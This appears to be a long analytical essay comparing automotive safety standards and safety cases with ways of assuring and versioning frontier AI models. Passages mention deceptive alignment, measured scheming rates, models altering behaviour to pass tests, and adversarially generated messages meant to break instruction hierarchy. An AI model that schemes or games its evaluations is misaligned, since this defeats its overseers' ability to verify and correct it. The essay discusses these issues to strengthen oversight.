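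They also question how some of the arguments work. The cyberattack template places evidence directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. This matters because supporters of frontier safety cases point to the use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. If AI developers do not adopt those industries' methods, the industries' experience is little evidence of whether the AI version will work.

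Their own example is a GSN argument whose top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events. One is that the model has chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while holding aims its developers do not share. The argument for each event divides into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. Each branch ends in evidence from published research, including work on filtering training data and monitoring models for deception.

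For CBRN capabilities, they also show the reasoning about risk that should lie behind such a diagram:

1. The model learns about weapons from its training data, and the developer cannot remove all the relevant text because there is too much data.
2. The developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers so that it refuses dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. To reduce the remaining risk, the developer trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, a technique called deliberative alignment.
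4. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects. Training on human ratings can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, for example.

The steps show which decision each piece of evidence supports. A reviewer could ask why the developer did not filter more data in step 1 before turning to step 2. A test report on the finished model would not prompt the reviewer to ask this.

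The criticism is only partly fair to the earlier proposals. Buhl and colleagues write that a developer should sketch the safety argument during development, use it to choose safeguards, keep evidence along the way and update the case after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but call it brief. The worked example supports their view, since nearly all its evidence concerns the finished model.

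A harder problem is that development records show less about an AI model than about a mechanical part. An engineer who thickens a fan blade can calculate how much more force it will withstand, but a developer who filters weapons research out of the training data cannot calculate the effect and learns it mainly by testing the finished model. Much of the through-life evidence is therefore release testing. The record of the filtering still has some independent value. Buhl and colleagues warn that future models may change their behaviour to pass tests, and a model cannot hide dangerous knowledge this way if its developer can show that the relevant text was never in the training data.

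The example also combines evidence from studies of different models, so it illustrates how a case could be structured but doesn't show that any one developer could complete it. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But these rates were measured in tests, and a developer would still need to know how often similar situations arise in use and how much harm would follow.

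Engineers usually assess risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues recognise that the severity of human extinction seems infinite. They use a principle from British safety law, under which a company must reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. The risk owner can then decide when the risk is low enough, but if the risk owner is the developer, the people who bear most of the risk have no part in the decision.

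The reply is a convincing argument for starting the safety case early, but it gives less support to copying ISO 26262. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into "hard standards" because they value a case that adapts to its context. They do see promise in an AI equivalent of ASILs, backed by industry standards, although they note that safety engineers have long had reservations about such levels. A developer could follow their advice by recording its safety decisions from the start of training, without adopting the clauses of ISO 26262.

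### Hazards that nobody can list

The first objection to copying the lifecycle for general-purpose models is that they have no item definition. Without a boundary around what the model does, engineers cannot list every possible malfunction, and some of its capabilities become known only after release. Buhl and colleagues accept that assessing every possible risk scenario individually is virtually impossible.

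A developer can respond by narrowing the case to catastrophic risks, as most of the frontier proposals do. Clymer and colleagues, for example, set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask how to treat a flaw that sometimes does less harm. If a developer has trained a model towards the wrong goal, it would be odd to call the flaw a hazard only once the damage reaches a billion dollars. Somebody has to decide which harms count, and a thorough argument about those harms doesn't cover the rest. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by specialists in software assurance, lists addressing the wrong risks as one of three main ways assurance could fail.

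Leaving the item definition to the company that uses the model works for a hospital tool, but not for the same model offered to the public as a general assistant, because no downstream company writes a hazard analysis for what millions of people ask it. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases may have to cover specific applications rather than general release. Following that suggestion strictly would mean withdrawing the open-ended access that makes these models popular.

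ISO 26262 does not cover deliberate misuse. If someone asks a model how to make a pathogen more infectious and it answers correctly, no component has malfunctioned, and the same ability would be useful to a vaccine researcher. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, but carmakers handle deliberate attacks under a separate cybersecurity standard.

The exposure rating behind an ASIL is also a poor fit for attackers, because past frequency is a poor guide to what they will do. A camera failing in rain does not make rain more common, but a person trying to get around a model's safeguards looks for requests that defeat them and can share any that work. A prompt that nobody used last week may therefore be in thousands of conversations today.

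This objection is stronger against the ISO 26262 hazard analysis than against safety cases. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety and security arguments have developed separately and are hard to combine, but researchers have tried. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the AI Security Institute, published an example safety case for safeguards against misuse. A developer can claim that its safeguards would stop a capable attacker and support this with tests by people who tried to break them. That evidence holds only until someone finds a new way to break the safeguards, which is why Buhl and colleagues include the discovery of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) among the events that should trigger an update.

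### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began studying safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when she was advising the presidential commission on the spill and many people told her that safety cases would solve the industry's problems. She concluded the opposite. In her MIT paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she restricts the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, and her main concern is that the argument runs in that direction.

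Leveson (2014) summarises her objections in *NYTimes*, a safety engineers' mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article. People tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), so an engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find reasons why it is. A reviewer who reads the finished argument is prone to the same bias. Leveson adds that most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect.

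Leveson next objects that if companies may choose any argument, regulators need the expertise to judge all of them. She describes a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how he could know that the calculations were even reasonable, he had no answer. *Formalism in Safety Cases* raises a similar doubt about how reliably a person can evaluate the safety case for a real system, given its size.

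Safety cases also need many reviewers. By Leveson's count, Norway had about 100 people auditing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She expected an American system of safety cases to end in inadequate oversight. AI regulators would have far fewer companies to review, but they would face the same competition for expert staff. Buhl and colleagues treat review capacity as a problem governments must solve before relying on safety cases.

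Leveson still favors imposing requirements on companies. Later in the same discussion, Leveson (2014) recommended the approach of MIL-STD-882, a US military standard that requires specific tasks, including hazard analysis, and a plan for carrying them out. She had recently examined a new air traffic control standard that set goals rather than tasks. Experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and checked it, but she found that the supporting analysis missed important cases and used probabilities "pulled from thin air".

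Her critique therefore counts against goal-based safety cases more than against a prescribed lifecycle. It still gives some reason to doubt ISO 26262, because she also criticised the air traffic standard for assuming that only component failures cause accidents. As an alternative, she favours rules based on historical precedent, but general-purpose models have little history from which a regulator could derive them.

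### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known example of what Leveson fears is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely explanation is that escaped fuel touched a hot air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a year or two before.

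The Nimrod Review, published in 2009 after an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people working on the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years, and treated the work as paperwork. The finished safety case left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, so the ministry lost its best chance of preventing the accident.

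In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe when "it manifestly was not", and an organisation distracted by restructuring and budget cuts. In his view, safety cases in general had become bulky documents written by consultants and had created a culture of "paper safety" that gave people a false sense of security. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and do little to make the system safe.

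A prescribed lifecycle might not have prevented the failure of the Nimrod safety case. The engineers had a process and produced the documents, but they had decided beforehand what the case would conclude. A developer that has already announced a release date for its model could do the same with a complete set of ISO 26262 work products. Independent review is meant to catch this, but the Nimrod's outside adviser did not stop the flawed case.

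Haddon-Cave proposed replacing the safety case with a "risk case". Under the new name, engineers would have known to look for danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Some writers on frontier AI have since suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. They seem not to have noticed that Haddon-Cave wanted the risk case to replace the safety case.

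### Replies from the safety engineers

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends safety cases from a regulator's point of view. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore system after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people, and he later designed Australia's offshore regulator. He therefore knows the subject well but has a stake in it.

Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a real danger and thinks this is why British and Australian regulators rigorously challenge each case. He thinks Leveson pays too little attention to the regulators' role and relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which he regards as a seriously flawed example. He says mature systems use both rules and goals. Rules alone suit the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which Leveson cites as a success, because one organisation runs a small number of similar vessels, but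 offshore platforms vary too much for one set of rules to cover them all.

AI models fall between these examples. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they use similar methods, which favours common rules. But the methods change quickly, and customers adapt the same model to very different work. Rules for identifying versions or keeping test records could apply to every developer, but a rule that prescribed a particular test for dangerous capabilities might be out of date within a year.

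Piper Alpha also shows the limits of prescription. An engineer in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another discussion on the same mailing list, points out that the platform had a deluge system, fire-resistant living quarters, lifeboats and an emergency shutdown. He suggests that the inquiry's call for a safety case was a request to explain how this equipment would together make the platform safe. A model developer could likewise record its data, freeze its weights and pass its tests without explaining why that makes the model safe enough.

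Other engineers dispute how much the bias matters. In *NYTimes* (2014), Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asks why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who check civil aircraft designs. Leveson could answer that aviation has detailed rules and long experience to check the argument against. Ladkin's question still suggests that the bias is manageable when reviewers have something firm to compare the case with, but reviewers of AI models have little to use so far.

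### Greenblatt's alternative

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has a similar worry about AI companies. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he expects that asking researchers to argue for a model's safety will distort their thinking. He thinks the pressure on them will be worse because a company that cannot make a good case will probably proceed anyway and will want the document to make it look good. He does not expect companies to produce serious safety cases addressing the risks that worry him most.

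He would instead ask for a risk report that gathers all the significant evidence for and against catastrophic risk at a company, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and areas where nobody has enough evidence to rule a risk out. The report would not need to judge the level of risk. He argues that people disagree so much about the dangers of advanced AI that a shared body of evidence is more useful than one company's conclusion.

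Greenblatt considers an objection to his own proposal. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. A company writing a safety case would then conclude that it cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop, while a company writing a risk report would conclude that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue.

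He agrees that the burden of proof should lie with the developer. But he doubts that a weak safety case would provoke strong action, and he thinks the emphasis on safety makes employees less likely to look for risks. As a compromise, he suggests a company could write a safety case and include it in the risk report, where others could criticise it. He and the people he criticises would then disagree only about which document comes first. A reader commenting on his post adds that a safety case will probably accompany each new model, while a company can publish a risk report at any time, which would be an advantage for models that change between major releases.

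Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is attacking a bad safety case. A good one, in their view, gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants. This addresses his complaint about the document but not the one about incentives. If a company intends to release its model whatever the evidence, starting earlier gives it more time to write a persuasive case, and only someone with the power to delay the release could change that.

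*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, examines the company's first risk report, which runs to 104 pages and is organised by type of catastrophic risk. The commentator finds some risks conspicuously missing and proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain each omission. Greenblatt's format therefore also has the problem of incomplete hazard lists. The proposed section closely resembles the UL 4600 rule that a company must cover a listed topic or justify leaving it out.

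### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Neither side has good evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote in her 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source for this and that the published North Sea data do not support it. In the 2014 discussion, Leveson notes that civil aviation has one of the best safety records and relies on prescriptive rules. But this comparison depends on what counts as a safety case. Ladkin includes the documents that aircraft makers submit for certification, which would make aviation an example in favour of safety cases.

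Comparing countries is no easier. Leveson says that Britain's safety record was exceptional at least a century before safety cases were introduced, so they may not explain the low rate of workplace deaths that supporters cite. Governments also tend to introduce safety cases as part of wider reforms after a disaster, so researchers cannot easily separate their effect from that of new regulators or a change in attitudes. Major accidents are rare, which leaves little data to compare, and counts of minor injuries do not help because a platform with few minor injuries may still be at high risk of an explosion.

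The existing research mostly reports opinions. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for the British safety regulator. The review found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, largely by forcing them to examine their operations systematically, which some had never done before. Opinions were mixed on whether the rules improved safety culture, and some companies questioned the cost.

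Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who have spent years developing the safety case method, conclude in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for its value is poor. Habli is also one of the three critics who want AI developers to adopt fuller safety cases. The main study they found, by Rinehart and colleagues, relies on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Practitioners are often positive, but the study cannot show whether spending the same money on testing or better design would have prevented more accidents.

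Habli and colleagues explain that stronger evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and none is likely to pay for two versions of a safety programme so that researchers can compare them. Most other safety methods, including prescriptive standards, have the same problem, so the weak evidence for safety cases is not a reason to prefer the alternatives.

They propose studying how safety cases change what engineers do, and testing rival explanations of the benefit against what researchers observe in the workplace. One possible explanation is that assembling the argument by hand helps engineers understand their system better. If so, a tool that updates the case automatically after every change to a model, as Lee and colleagues propose, could keep the document current but remove much of its benefit.

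## Whether a safety requirement can be traced to a trained model

Engineers rely on trace links to connect a safety case's claims to the product, whether they assemble the case by hand or with a tool. In the AEB example, a programmer can follow requirement 114 (both sensors must agree) to a function in the code, read it and see that it meets the requirement. A trained model has no such function to read, and the difficulty starts with the requirement itself.

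### What a trace link assumes

As Salay and colleagues explain, the V-model assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and can check each refinement against the level above. If both are true, an assessor can follow the links from hazard to code without a gap.

Each step from a safety goal to a more detailed requirement also depends on knowledge about the world. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of preventing an emergency brake from activating unintentionally. To make this goal testable, engineers might require the brake to stay off unless the system has detected an obstacle. This assumes that braking is unintended only when there is no obstacle. Such assumptions can be wrong. In one court case, an airbag's designers had treated a certain acceleration as the sign of an accident,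 but a pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag fired and caused an accident.

Engineers can examine a rule about acceleration before they build an airbag, but for object recognition they have only samples, such as thousands of hours of labelled driving video. They adjust the parameters of a general-purpose function until it fits those samples. Spanfelner and colleagues see this as a gap in the V-model's chain of refinements, because the samples are only a partial specification and don't cover scenes outside the set. Testing every neuron in a network would confirm that each one computes correctly, but would not show whether the car brakes when it should.

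Salay and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They cite evidence that rules can only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. Engineers can still trace the requirement "identify pedestrians" to the hazard of hitting one. For the more detailed requirements below it, Salay and colleagues recommend partial specifications, which can still catch some errors. If no pedestrian is 9 feet tall, for instance, the system can reject any detection that is. Salay and colleagues would also require a specification for the training set, which engineers can check the images against.

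They think better data alone is unlikely to lower the error rate enough at high ASILs, so they would add protection such as a second recogniser with a different model and training set.

### The stop-sign example

Hawkins (2025) works through such a chain for BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. In the example, a component finds road signs in camera images, and the main hazard is that the car misses a stop sign.

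| Level | What the team records | How it follows from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | A tolerated number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | Safety analysis under ISO 26262 |
| AI component | Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position | Expected number of signs, frame rate, speed and braking distance |
| Neural network | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of weather, light, obstruction and damage to signs | A check that this score satisfies the component's requirements |
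| Data | UK signs only, equal numbers of each sign, and every viable combination of conditions | Judgement about what the network needs to see |
| Trained model | One set of weights, chosen from many candidates | Training, then comparison of test scores |
| Verification | Results on a dataset that other people built | Measurement against the 0.90 limit |

Mean average precision is a single score that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates the signs. Hawkins gives no figure for the tolerated misses, so the safety requirement at the top of the chain is a placeholder.

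Converting misses per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames requires an assumption about how errors cluster, because two networks can both meet the frame requirement and miss very different numbers of signs. Suppose that a car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles and gets ten frames of each (both figures are invented). If the network misses 5% of frames independently, the chance of missing a given sign in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But if it detects 95% of signs in every frame and never detects the other 5%, perhaps because branches half cover them, the car misses 25 signs.

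A second weakness is that the requirement on false alarms is ambiguous. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Hawkins presumably means that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but the wording could also allow a false alarm in 99% of them.

The data requirements are easier to check. The team had about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, all from German roads, so it removed signs that British drivers never meet. It also found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. One requirement is demanding because the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage give 1,728 combinations, while the original dataset has about 1,200 images per type of sign on average. Most types of sign therefore cannot have an image of every combination unless many combinations are not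 viable.

An assessor can check every link down to the data by reading a calculation or questioning a judgement. The link from the data to the trained model is statistical. Good data makes it more likely that a model will meet the limits, but the team learns whether it has such a model only by testing. The team starts from the weights of a network built for an autonomous truck, trains many candidates, keeps those that meet the limits and picks the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. The chosen model stays above 0.90 until synthetic haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. That result supports a claim about images like the ones tested, but it does not directly estimate misses per 1,000 miles, because the testers added extra images of difficult conditions.

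### A rule from the Model Spec

A language model's developer has no vehicle team to supply requirements, so the behaviour specification has to supply them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model clear rules and cultivating good judgement. Clear rules are easier to trace. OpenAI's Model Spec has many of them. Its text also contains short alphanumeric codes, called focus areas, which resemble requirement numbers and which OpenAI uses to group its evaluation prompts.

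Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, counted 279 of these codes in the August 2026 version. They added 126 for principles that had none, for a total of 405 rules. Before that, nearly a third of the rules had no identifier that a developer could attach a test to.

One rule with an identifiable trail concerns conflicting instructions. The model should follow every applicable instruction except those that conflict with one from a higher authority. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), many safety and reliability problems can arise when a model gets this ordering wrong. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, built a training dataset for the rule at OpenAI and first wrote it as mathematics. They rank the sources of instructions as system, developer,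 user and tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of source *i*. Then, from the highest source to the lowest:

- if *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ have any responses in common, *B*ᵢ is the set of those responses;
- if they have none, *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, and the model ignores the instructions of source *i*.

If the system message demands valid JSON and the user asks for plain prose, no response satisfies both, so the user's request no longer applies. This rule for resolving conflicts is as complete as any requirement in Part 6 of ISO 26262. But *C*ᵢ, the set of responses that satisfy instruction *i*, is incomplete, because nobody can list every response that counts as, say, polite or safe. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by using only tasks that a short Python program can grade.

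Each task has a high-priority instruction, a grading program and a blank space for a conflicting message. During training, a second model writes this message, tests it on the model being trained and revises it to cause more failures. The model being trained receives a reward when its response passes the grader. Some tasks contain harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, so that the model cannot succeed by refusing everything. OpenAI has published the tasks and graders, but a full record of the training data would also need the messages that the second model wrote.

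Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this data and compared it with the original:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct priority, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Correct priority against human testers who adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Correct priority when system and developer instructions conflict | 86% | 86% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
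| Wins in chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

This is a good trace by the standards of the field because it links a written rule to identifiable tasks and then to a measured change. But in the third row, which tests conflicts between the top two levels of the ordering, the model did not improve, even though the training covered the whole ordering. A developer that recorded only the average would miss this and mark the rule as verified.

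Developers can also record the link from rule to data for many rules at once. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drew sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's document. For each set, one model wrote requests meant to provoke a violation and another answered them. When an answer broke the rules, *SpecAlign* paired it with a compliant answer and used the pair for training. Each starting prompt relates to a specific rule, so a developer could store that rule's identifier with the pair.

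Wang and colleagues repeated this for ten rule sets, with 277 to 720 pairs each, on three open models. Average compliance rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. But they trained on all the pairs for a rule set together, so the scores do not show which pairs improved compliance with which rule.

### Testing models against their specifications

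OpenAI also tests its released models against the whole document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 focus areas. Each prompt has a short rubric for judging compliance. In one prompt, the developer limits the model to one haiku per response and the user asks for three, so only a single haiku complies. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the specification, the conversation and the rubric, then scores compliance from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

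GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading too much into the absolute figures, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur. The test has fewer than three prompts per focus area, and they describe simple everyday situations rather than attempts to trick the model. An assessor could use the result to find sections where a model is weak, but it is hardly enough to close a safety requirement.

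In car development, an unmet safety requirement would normally hold up the release, but an AI model may be released before it meets everything in its behaviour specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it usually aims up to three months ahead of current models. It adds that models also depart from the specification because training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, cannot cover every situation, and can produce the right answers for reasons that fail in other situations. A developer could still use such a document for requirements by marking which rules a given release must meet and which are targets. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a failed test is a defect or work in progress.

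Outside tests give lower scores and expose problems with the grading. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models with 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its minimum standard was that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when another copy of that model is the judge. Anthropic's models did so 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Anthropic's result is for its 2023 constitution and does not carry over to the one it published in January 2026. *Constitutional Adherence* describes a test of the newer constitution in which an investigator model builds scenarios from 40 areas of the text and scores each conversation from -3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. A score of 0 can mean either that the behaviour was unremarkable or that the conversation never touched the dimension, so a row of zeros does not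 show that the dimension was tested.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full Model Spec and measured how far they agreed when assessing 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of the responses, o3 in 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37%. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

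A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, and another rejected it because leaving out established science was inaccurate. ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass and fail criteria for each test of an AI component, but here the judges disagreed about the criterion itself. Guo and Wolfe's rubrics reduce this problem but add a second layer of requirements beneath the published one.

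### Faults in the specification

Models fail some tests because the requirement is flawed. In its document, OpenAI told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only a disclaimer and generic advice. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, judges therefore marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. In ISO 26262 terms, the models failed verification against a requirement that should not have passed validation.

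Contradictions between rules are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in the behaviour of twelve models, using more than 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a task closely and giving sound business advice. They expected models to disagree most where the specification gives unclear guidance. The results from five OpenAI models fit this. All five broke the specification on 0.7% of the requests where they disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Some of these cases involved real conflicts, for example between assuming that a user has good intentions and withholding information that might be dangerous.

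Xie and colleagues object that models can disagree for reasons other than a contradiction in the rules, and that a contradiction goes unnoticed if all the models resolve it the same way. They instead searched the text of their 405 rules, which they sorted into 32 groups by topic and authority. They asked a model to report a conflict between two rules only if it could describe a concrete situation in which no response would satisfy both. The model found 13 candidate conflicts for $55.62, and two human reviewers confirmed five.

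One conflict arises when a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. Leaving the error in breaks the rule that code should run, but correcting it breaks the rule against unrequested changes. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. The search probably missed some conflicts, because it compared only rules in the same group.

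Five conflicts among 405 rules is not many, and a carmaker's requirements contain mistakes too. The search also used few enough resources to repeat with every new version. A developer that keeps identifiers for its rules could adopt this check immediately, whatever it decides about the rest of the lifecycle.

### From a rule to the weights

A developer can already record most of the chain for a language model: the version of the rule, the examples and graders written for it, the training run that used them, the test prompts, and the result for a stated set of weights. Outsiders see little of this. Xie and colleagues note that nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the Model Spec it used to train a given model. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds significant gaps both in evidence from observing a model's behaviour and in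 evidence about the developer's process. A law or a contract could close these gaps by requiring disclosure.

Even the company that trained the model has no link from a rule to particular weights. The same weights take part in writing poems, refusing requests and ranking instructions. No group of weights has a requirement number, so an engineer who finds a strange weight can't trace it back to a hazard the way a programmer can trace a strange line of code.

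Interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, might supply part of the link. If researchers found a set of connections whose removal made a model ignore the order of authority and changed little else, the developer could record that set as the place where the model implements the rule. The developer would also need evidence that no other part of the network can override the rule in untested conversations, which is much harder to get. The record might be valid only until the next retraining, because retraining can rearrange the network even when the data stay the same, as Salay and colleagues point out.

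Training-data attribution starts from a particular output and estimates which training examples most influenced it. It could show whether a model follows a rule because of the examples written for that rule or because of other training data. That would strengthen the link between the rule and the data, but the method traces outputs to examples rather than to weights, and its results are estimates.

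For now, the before-and-after comparison by Guo and colleagues is the more dependable evidence. It shows that one set of training data changed one kind of behaviour, but not how. Repeating the comparison for each of the 405 rules would take hundreds of training runs, so a developer would have to reserve it for the rules that matter most to safety.

Where a complete trace is essential, the developer can enforce the requirement outside the model. A conventional program can check that an answer is valid JSON before it reaches the user, just as a height limit can reject the detection of a 9-foot pedestrian. Engineers can trace such a program under Part 6 as it stands. This works only for properties that a program can test, which excludes most of what a behaviour specification covers.

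When a requirement is implemented only in a model's weights, engineers can't trace it to specific parts of the model, which makes the side effects of a change hard to predict. Training GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions correctly also made its answers less popular with users. Guo and colleagues had to train the model and measure the results to find this out, whereas an engineer working on conventional software could have checked beforehand whether the two functions shared code.

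## What must be recorded to identify a deployed model

Guo and colleagues could measure the side effects of their training because they had two versions of GPT-5-Mini and knew which was which. A company that changes its model every few weeks, and the software around it more often, will lose track of its versions unless it keeps records. Car developers keep these records through configuration management.

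### Versions and baselines in a car

Clause 7 of Part 8 requires a carmaker to be able to reproduce each work product and the conditions under which engineers created it, and to trace how earlier and current versions differ. The clause gives little detail on how to do this, so companies use more general guidance. ISO (2017) divides configuration management into planning, identification, change control, status accounting (recording which versions exist and where they are in use) and audit (checking that the product matches the record).

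NASA recommends a unique identifier for each version of each item, and points out that a versioning tool can't number things that nobody enters into it, such as hardware. Requirements, code and test results often sit in different tools, so a baseline needs a label that identifies one version of each. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, keeps everything in GitHub and creates baselines by tagging the repositories, according to its *Configuration Management Plan*.

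Reproducing an old software version requires a compatible build environment and test equipment as well as the source code. Suppose an owner complains in 2034 that a car with AEB release 4.2 braked without cause. The engineers would need to rebuild that release and repeat its tests. The safety consultancy exida warns that the latest build environment or test equipment may no longer support the older software. Eclipse S-CORE's *Configuration Management Process Requirements* call for permanently storing at least every platform release and the open-source tools used to make it, so that they remain available for the life of the cars.

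### Data that changes behaviour without changing code

An annex to Part 6 covers software whose behaviour depends on separate data. This data includes calibration data, such as the AEB threshold, and configuration data, which controls how engineers build the software, for example by leaving out cyclist detection in a cheaper car. Engineers must specify each item's permitted values, purpose and known dependencies on other data. They also need a way to detect unintended changes to safety-related calibration data. If the threshold may lie between 0.6 and 1.6 seconds before impact (invented figures), the control unit can reject a value of 16, and an error-detecting code can reveal a corrupted value that is still within the range.

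A model's weights resemble calibration data, which ISO 26262 requires carmakers to control as carefully as code. The program that runs a language model is fairly short and can run many different models, so the weights account for most of the difference in behaviour. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for every conversation, is plain text that an employee can edit in seconds. The comparison with calibration data fails for permitted values, because no engineer can state a safe range for one weight or list its dependencies on billions of others. Error detection still works, since a program can detect a changed file without interpreting its contents.

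UN Regulation No. 156, on vehicle software updates, lets a carmaker give the software behind each approved function an RX software identification number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of the regulation that covers the function. Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars, so the AEB software would have an R152SWIN. An inspector can read the number through a standard electronic interface, and the carmaker must keep a register of the software versions behind it, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. The number must change when an update requires a new or extended approval, but it may stay the same after a small bug fix. It therefore identifies an approved state, and the register is needed to identify the exact software.

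### A baseline for a language model

Most of a model's configuration items are files, and a developer can identify each file by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash.

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it to summarise patient notes and runs it for hospitals. Its baseline for release 3.1 might look like this, with invented entries and shortened hashes:

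| Configuration item | Entry in the baseline | A change that could alter the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | notes-7, 16-bit, hash 9c41; parent model, hash 02be | Compressing the weights to 8-bit numbers |
| Training data and code | Dataset 12, hash d70a; code, hash 5e18; grader settings 6; random seed 41 | Removing one hospital's records |
| Tokenizer (splits text into units called tokens) | Hash 77c3 | Splitting doses such as "0.5 mg" differently |
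| System prompt | Version 18, hash b2f6 | Adding the sentence "Be brief" |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (randomness) 0.2; at most 800 tokens | A lower limit that cuts off the list of allergies |
| Serving software | Inference engine 4.3; compiler 2.9; routing rules 31 | A compiler update that rounds numbers differently |
| Serving hardware | Chip type B, eight per server | Moving to another manufacturer's chips |
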